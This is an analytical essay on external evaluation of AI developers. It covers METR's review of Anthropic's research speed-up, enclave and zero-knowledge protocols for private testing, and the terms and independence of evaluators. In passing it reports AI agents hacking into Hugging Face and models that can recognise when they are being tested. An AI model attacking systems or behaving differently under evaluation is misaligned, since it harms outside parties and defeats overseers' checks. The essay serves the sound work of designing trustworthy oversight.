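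The first finding is the safest to believe, and part of it will become easier to check as Anthropic releases the models and outsiders can test them. But according to Infobae, METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The last finding deserves the least weight because METR was not confident in it and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

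METR says that much of the redacted material is open to several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence, but a reader who saw everything might end up less certain than METR's headline figure suggests.

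Redaction also draws readers' attention to what is left unredacted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as a main point that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. That number came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR considered it very weak evidence.

METR's estimate is hard to compare with Anthropic's own claim because the two use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI was making its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's doubling compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, so both can be true. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and AI would have made research only about 1.7 times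 as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). METR may well be right that the August report understated the acceleration, but these two figures do not establish it.

Letting METR publish was also not clearly against Anthropic's interest. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news that its progress had doubled could attract investors as well as alarm regulators. A reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up, since even the bottom of METR's range is 30% faster than before. Any view about the cause is less certain.

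### When both sides have secrets

A trusted reviewer has to see the developer's secrets, and many of these are too valuable to show to anyone. Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the resulting conflict in terms of sets. The developer (M) and the evaluator (E) each have a private set P of things they want to keep from the other, and a required set R of things they need from the other. A privacy problem arises if P_M overlaps with R_E, for example because the evaluator needs the model's weights and the developer won't share them. The problem is mutual if P_E also overlaps with R_M.

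The evaluator's most important secret is usually its test questions. If the questions leaked, developers could train on them, and questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. The developer may not need to read the questions, but it does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator types, which would reveal the questions.

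Most external evaluators send their questions to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer could record everything. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, not on their fully private set.

One argument for letting developers watch an evaluation is that they could help the evaluators find more. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's early models, Anthropic said it could have done this if it had known the evaluators' approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but argue that a developer can give evaluators more access and information without seeing the test. They think the added independence may justify the loss of efficiency.

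### A secret test of a secret model

Secure enclaves and digital fingerprints could together let an evaluator run a secret test on a secret model. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large secret file from the code.

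1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads a model, asks it each question, marks the answers and outputs only the total score. Both read the program and calculate its fingerprint.
2. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the evaluator publishes one of the questions and marking key. Neither can now swap files unnoticed.
3. The program starts inside the enclave and creates its own encryption keys. The chip then issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running and which keys belong to it. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
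4. Both sides check the attestation. If the program is the right one, each encrypts its file so that only the enclave can open it, and sends it in.
5. The program opens the files, confirms that they match the published fingerprints, and runs the test.
6. It outputs the score together with all three fingerprints, signs the result and deletes the files. Anyone can check the signature.

Restricting the output to a total score protects both sides. A test of 400 questions has 401 possible scores, so one result reveals less than 9 bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up trillions of bits. A dishonest evaluator could learn far more if it could also take away the model's full answers.

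Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration, by Andrew Trask and others, of private evaluation in an enclave. It could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. The protocol above also reveals the architecture, because the evaluator has to read the program that runs the model, and that program contains the architecture. A neutral third party could read it instead, but both sides would then have to trust that party.

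They also have to trust the chip. Researchers have broken commercial enclaves by attaching equipment to machines they physically controlled, so an evaluator should be wary of an enclave in the developer's own building. A data centre that neither side controls would be safer.

### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, answers the evaluator's question, and attaches a proof that the fingerprinted weights produced that answer. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

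The evaluator's questions are less well protected. Bucknall and colleagues note that two existing proposals for this kind of audit assume the developer can see the whole audit. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by revealing the questions only after the developer has published the model's fingerprint, when it is too late to train the model on them. The evaluator will still need new questions for the next audit.

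Computing time is the larger obstacle. The zkLLM system, published in 2024, could prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours per run, and a 400-question test would take more than ten months on similar hardware. Newer methods and more chips would shorten this, but proving every step of a long task by a frontier agent would still take a huge amount of computing.

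Spot checks are more practical. The developer could commit to all 400 answers, and the evaluator could then pick 20 at random and ask for proofs of those. If the developer had faked 10% of the answers, the evaluator would catch at least one fake about 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed score applies only to the model whose fingerprint it carries, and the developer could give its customers a different model. To rule this out, the servers that answer customers would have to attest to the same fingerprint, and also to the system prompt, safety filters and tools, which all affect how the model behaves. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, as a simpler first step, giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help people tell versions apart when the developer is honest, but without technical checks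 a dishonest developer could put the same identifier on two models.

Neither method can show that the evaluator chose a good test. An enclave will sign a misleading score if the test is too easy, if the evaluator ran the model badly, or if the developer had trained on the questions. A model that can recognise a test can still do so inside an enclave. The developer could also run the test with different variants and publish only the best result, unless the program automatically adds every run to a public list.

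These methods would have solved only a small part of the problem with METR's November assessment. An enclave could have taken Anthropic's secret benchmark scores, calculated the growth rate and signed the figure of 1.9. That would have ruled out arithmetic mistakes, but it would not have shown that Anthropic had run the benchmarks properly. METR's view of how much of the speed-up came from AI also rested partly on interviews and on judgements about conflicting evidence, which no program can certify.

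A fingerprint could still make the redactions easier to accept. Anthropic and METR could publish a fingerprint of the full 100-page report now and release the report in, say, three years, when rivals would gain much less from it. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had altered it and judge whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions. Both organisations would also know now that outsiders would eventually check their work.

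## Who controls the evaluator's scope and findings

A fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered a finished report, but it cannot show which questions the developer ruled out or what the evaluator omitted to stay on good terms. As long as access is voluntary, the developer chooses the evaluator, has to agree to the scope and can end the relationship. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

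### Whether embedded evaluators are less candid

An outsider who downloads a model and tests it can publish the results without asking anyone. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer's premises and systems, needs the company's consent for datasets and interviews and may have planned a year of research around them. A harsh report could put that access and research at risk. On this argument, deeper access makes an evaluator's verdict less trustworthy because the evaluator has more to lose.

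The argument leaves out how much more an embedded evaluator finds. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious fault, and that an embedded evaluator keeps quiet about half the faults it finds because it fears losing access.

| | Public access only | Embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a fault that exists | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of reporting a fault it has found | 100% | 50% |
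| Chance that the public hears of a fault that exists | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that there is a fault despite a clean report | 26% | 20% |

Even with that much self-censorship, the public learns of roughly twice as many faults with embedding as without it. It would learn of fewer only if the embedded evaluator reported less than a quarter of the faults it found. But readers can easily trust a clean report from an embedded evaluator too much. A reader who assumed that the evaluator reported everything would put the chance of a fault at 8%, when it is 20%.

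METR's record also suggests that publication terms matter more than depth of access. METR had little access and no right to publish when it first tested GPT-4 and Claude. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. That autumn, METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal evidence yet was free to publish its criticism of the company's August risk report.

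These cases cannot show how often evaluators hold back, because a dropped finding usually leaves no public record. The best available evidence is what evaluators admit.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After its agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

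OpenAI set the period the external evaluators could examine, June 26 to July 13. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. But the period excluded related behaviour during training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had proposed publicly the day before, and OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The investigators did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

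OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company admitted some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That was candid, but the outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore had to rely mainly on the company's own account of its conduct.

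The investigators' evidence improved a great deal over three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | OpenAI later estimated about 30% of the relevant activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of the relevant activity |

OpenAI originally planned only the first visit. It had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and it supplied the full record of the agents' messages late on the last day. Wijk and colleagues wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they offered OpenAI a choice between providing broader data and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly described. OpenAI chose to publish sooner because collecting the data would take much more time.

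The investigators then tried to trace a sample of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and succeeded for only three. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and invited the investigators back to see a much fuller record. One of the report's main findings, about the reliability of the transcripts, came only from this last visit. If the investigation had ended after two days, the public would have received a less complete report and would not have known what was missing.

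OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Wijk and colleagues also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on their drafts. Such edits are hard for outsiders to judge, because a change of emphasis can correct a misleading impression or make an embarrassing finding less prominent. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

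Their admission supports the worry about independence. But OpenAI supplied better data when the investigators wrote that the data were inadequate, which is evidence against the cruder charge that the company bought a favourable report. OpenAI's choice of scope probably limited what the public learned more than its redactions did, because the investigators had agreed not to ask some questions, and even honest reporting on the seven they examined could not answer those.

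### METR's pilot with four developers

METR had already tried giving companies less control over the final text. In its pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry, which the companies had no right to approve. They were given notice with a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

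Each company could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. Suppose six companies join such a pilot and two leave after receiving damaging private reports. Readers then see a report on only the four companies with better results and don't learn that any left. This skews the published results in the same way as reporting only the best of several test scores.

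METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Leaving out a claim that the evidence doesn't support is ordinary good practice. The fairness of METR's choices depends on whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. Avoiding comparisons also means that a company with better safeguards than its rivals gets no credit for them, and customers and regulators cannot tell which company that is.

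A reader of METR's summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring. It became less true in September, when the companies publicly promised independent evaluation and would have had to explain why a well-known evaluator had left. METR thinks later assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose, both to the assessor and to the public.

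### The autumn dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors a few days later. But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought strict control over publications as recently as October 5. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

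Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. Anthropic said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until the two had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

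OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The contract excerpts OpenAI published require an assessor to get written approval before any publication, and they define confidential information to include whatever the assessor discovers by using an unreleased model. An assessor who found a danger in such a model would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to warn anyone.

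The companies fear that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and forbidding evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but staff may say less to an evaluator in front of a colleague, and an evaluator tied to one developer depends even more on that developer. METR already uses a less intrusive method for its most sensitive work. Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name.

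In September, evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters reports that the evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed on October 14 that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that readers be told about any redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced its three tiers of access, which let METR publish without the company's approval.

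President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the signatories did not specify how it should work or who would control it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) describes the companies' commitments as voluntary.

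Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines, according to The Next Web (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). A developer can keep that promise while choosing its own evaluator and approving every sentence of the findings.

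### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under terms of the Apollo agreement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

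Apollo may publish a claim made by OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently. This protects OpenAI from a mistaken or disgruntled employee. It also lets OpenAI block a true claim when no other evidence exists, although Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to attest.

Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check the magazine's account, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. In the first phase, METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, though it can set its own priorities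 within that run.

Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which may improve the models but makes it closer to a contractor than an independent evaluator. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. He also argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12.

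OpenAI says that each assessor gets the access its assessment needs, and that the assessors helped develop the procedures. That is a fair answer for a narrow technical question, but it doesn't address the complaint about the choice of questions.

### Two accounts of three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

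The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. thezvi writes that all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report.

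Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to help an evaluator may share more than a policy allows, particularly if the policy is vague, and a company may enforce that policy more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. It would be unfair to conclude from the timing alone that OpenAI was punishing them for helping METR, or to accept the company's internal investigation as proof that it was not.

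The dismissals could make evaluations worse in either case. An engineer who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with an evaluator has a reason to answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an approved evaluator. It could also let a neutral person read the messages and judge whether the researchers broke the rules in force at the time.

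### A right of reply is not a veto

Developers have a fair claim to be heard before an evaluator publishes. Evaluators make mistakes, especially when they have only a few days to understand systems that others built over years. Wijk and colleagues, for example, thought a recurring label in the records referred to a stage of a project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A developer that sees the findings in advance can catch such errors before they damage its reputation.

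The arrangements below all let a developer respond to a report, but they give it very different amounts of power.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Advance sight | Read the findings before publication | The evaluator |
| Correction of errors | Point out mistakes and supply evidence | The evaluator |
| Published reply | Answer the report in its own words | Each side, over its own text |
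| Redaction | Remove defined kinds of secrets | The developer, over those passages |
| Approval | Block the report or insist on changes | The developer |

A right of reply lets a developer explain why it thinks a finding is wrong, and readers see both the finding and the objection, whereas a veto keeps both from them. A reply can also help the evaluator, because a developer that has had a week to point out errors will find it harder to dismiss the report as uninformed.

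Developers can use some of the milder arrangements almost as a veto. A developer with unlimited time to comment can delay a warning until the model is already on sale. A fixed comment period, such as the week METR allowed in its pilot, prevents this and can be extended when the developer offers new evidence. The Hugging Face report appeared 25 days after the investigators submitted their first draft, but they spent much of that time studying better data.

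A developer's comments on tone can also soften an evaluator's criticism. The evaluator should accept corrections that come with evidence but be free to ignore requests to sound kinder. It could keep every draft along with the developer's comments and let an independent reviewer read them later. The reviewer could then tell readers whether the developer had mostly corrected facts or softened criticism, without revealing confidential information.

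Letting the developer publish a reply creates another unfairness when the developer has unpublished data. The developer can claim that the data refute the evaluator, who may not be allowed to describe them. The developer should have to choose between letting the evaluator discuss the evidence and leaving it out of the reply.

A company's reply may not represent the employees a report criticises. If an evaluator finds that a team ignored alarms, the company may prefer to blame the team's leader rather than its own budget. The leader should have a chance to respond without her employer approving what she writes.

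Reports outside AI are also weaker when the party being judged must approve them. Governments approve the summary of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) consider this a more serious problem for the climate panel's independence than its funding.

### Money, assignment and retaliation

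Pooled funding reduces a developer's financial influence over an evaluator. Donors pay into a common fund, and its managers pay the evaluator, so no single donor can easily punish it for a harsh report. METR receives some of its money from such funds and the rest mainly from other donors. It accepts nothing from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors. It promises that payment never depends on the results, but an assessor who wants another contract may still prefer not to upset the client.

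Independent funding does not by itself give an evaluator access, however. METR still relies on developers for models and free computing, and the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits in six days. Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. These ties do not prove bias, and few people without industry experience could do the work. But Tucker and colleagues argue that naming the UN panel's donors does not manage their influence, and the same reasoning applies here.

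When a third party assigns the evaluator, the developer can't choose its own. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a developer that chooses freely can hire that one every time, while a random draw would select that evaluator one time in five.

The best evidence for assigning evaluators comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

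The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of assignment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than judging whether a model is hiding something, which far fewer people can do. A government may have its own reasons to favour some companies, so the body that assigns evaluators would need to be independent too. Even so, the experiment shows that auditors doing the same work can behave quite differently when the companies they judge no longer choose or pay them.

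Assigning an evaluator does little good if the developer can still restrict the questions or refuse entry. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted the law to require, after a serious enough incident, the kind of access that American crash investigators have. Under such a law, the company would no longer decide whether an investigation happens or which dates it covers.

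People were asking for protection from retaliation in AI before they began arguing about embedded evaluators. In March 2024, researchers asked for a "safe harbor" because they feared that companies would close their accounts or sue them for testing models without permission, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for similar protection for staff and for an anonymous way to warn the public and regulators, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

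An embedded evaluator needs protection against losing access. A contract could give it a fixed term, let the developer end the work early only for a stated reason such as a security breach, and allow the evaluator to announce any early termination. The evaluator would still have to worry about renewal unless a third party assigned it, so contract protections and third-party assignment work better together.

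Employees need to know which facts they may share, with whom and through what channel. A general promise not to punish anyone for raising safety concerns would not have settled the dispute at OpenAI, because the company says it fired the three researchers for how they handled information.
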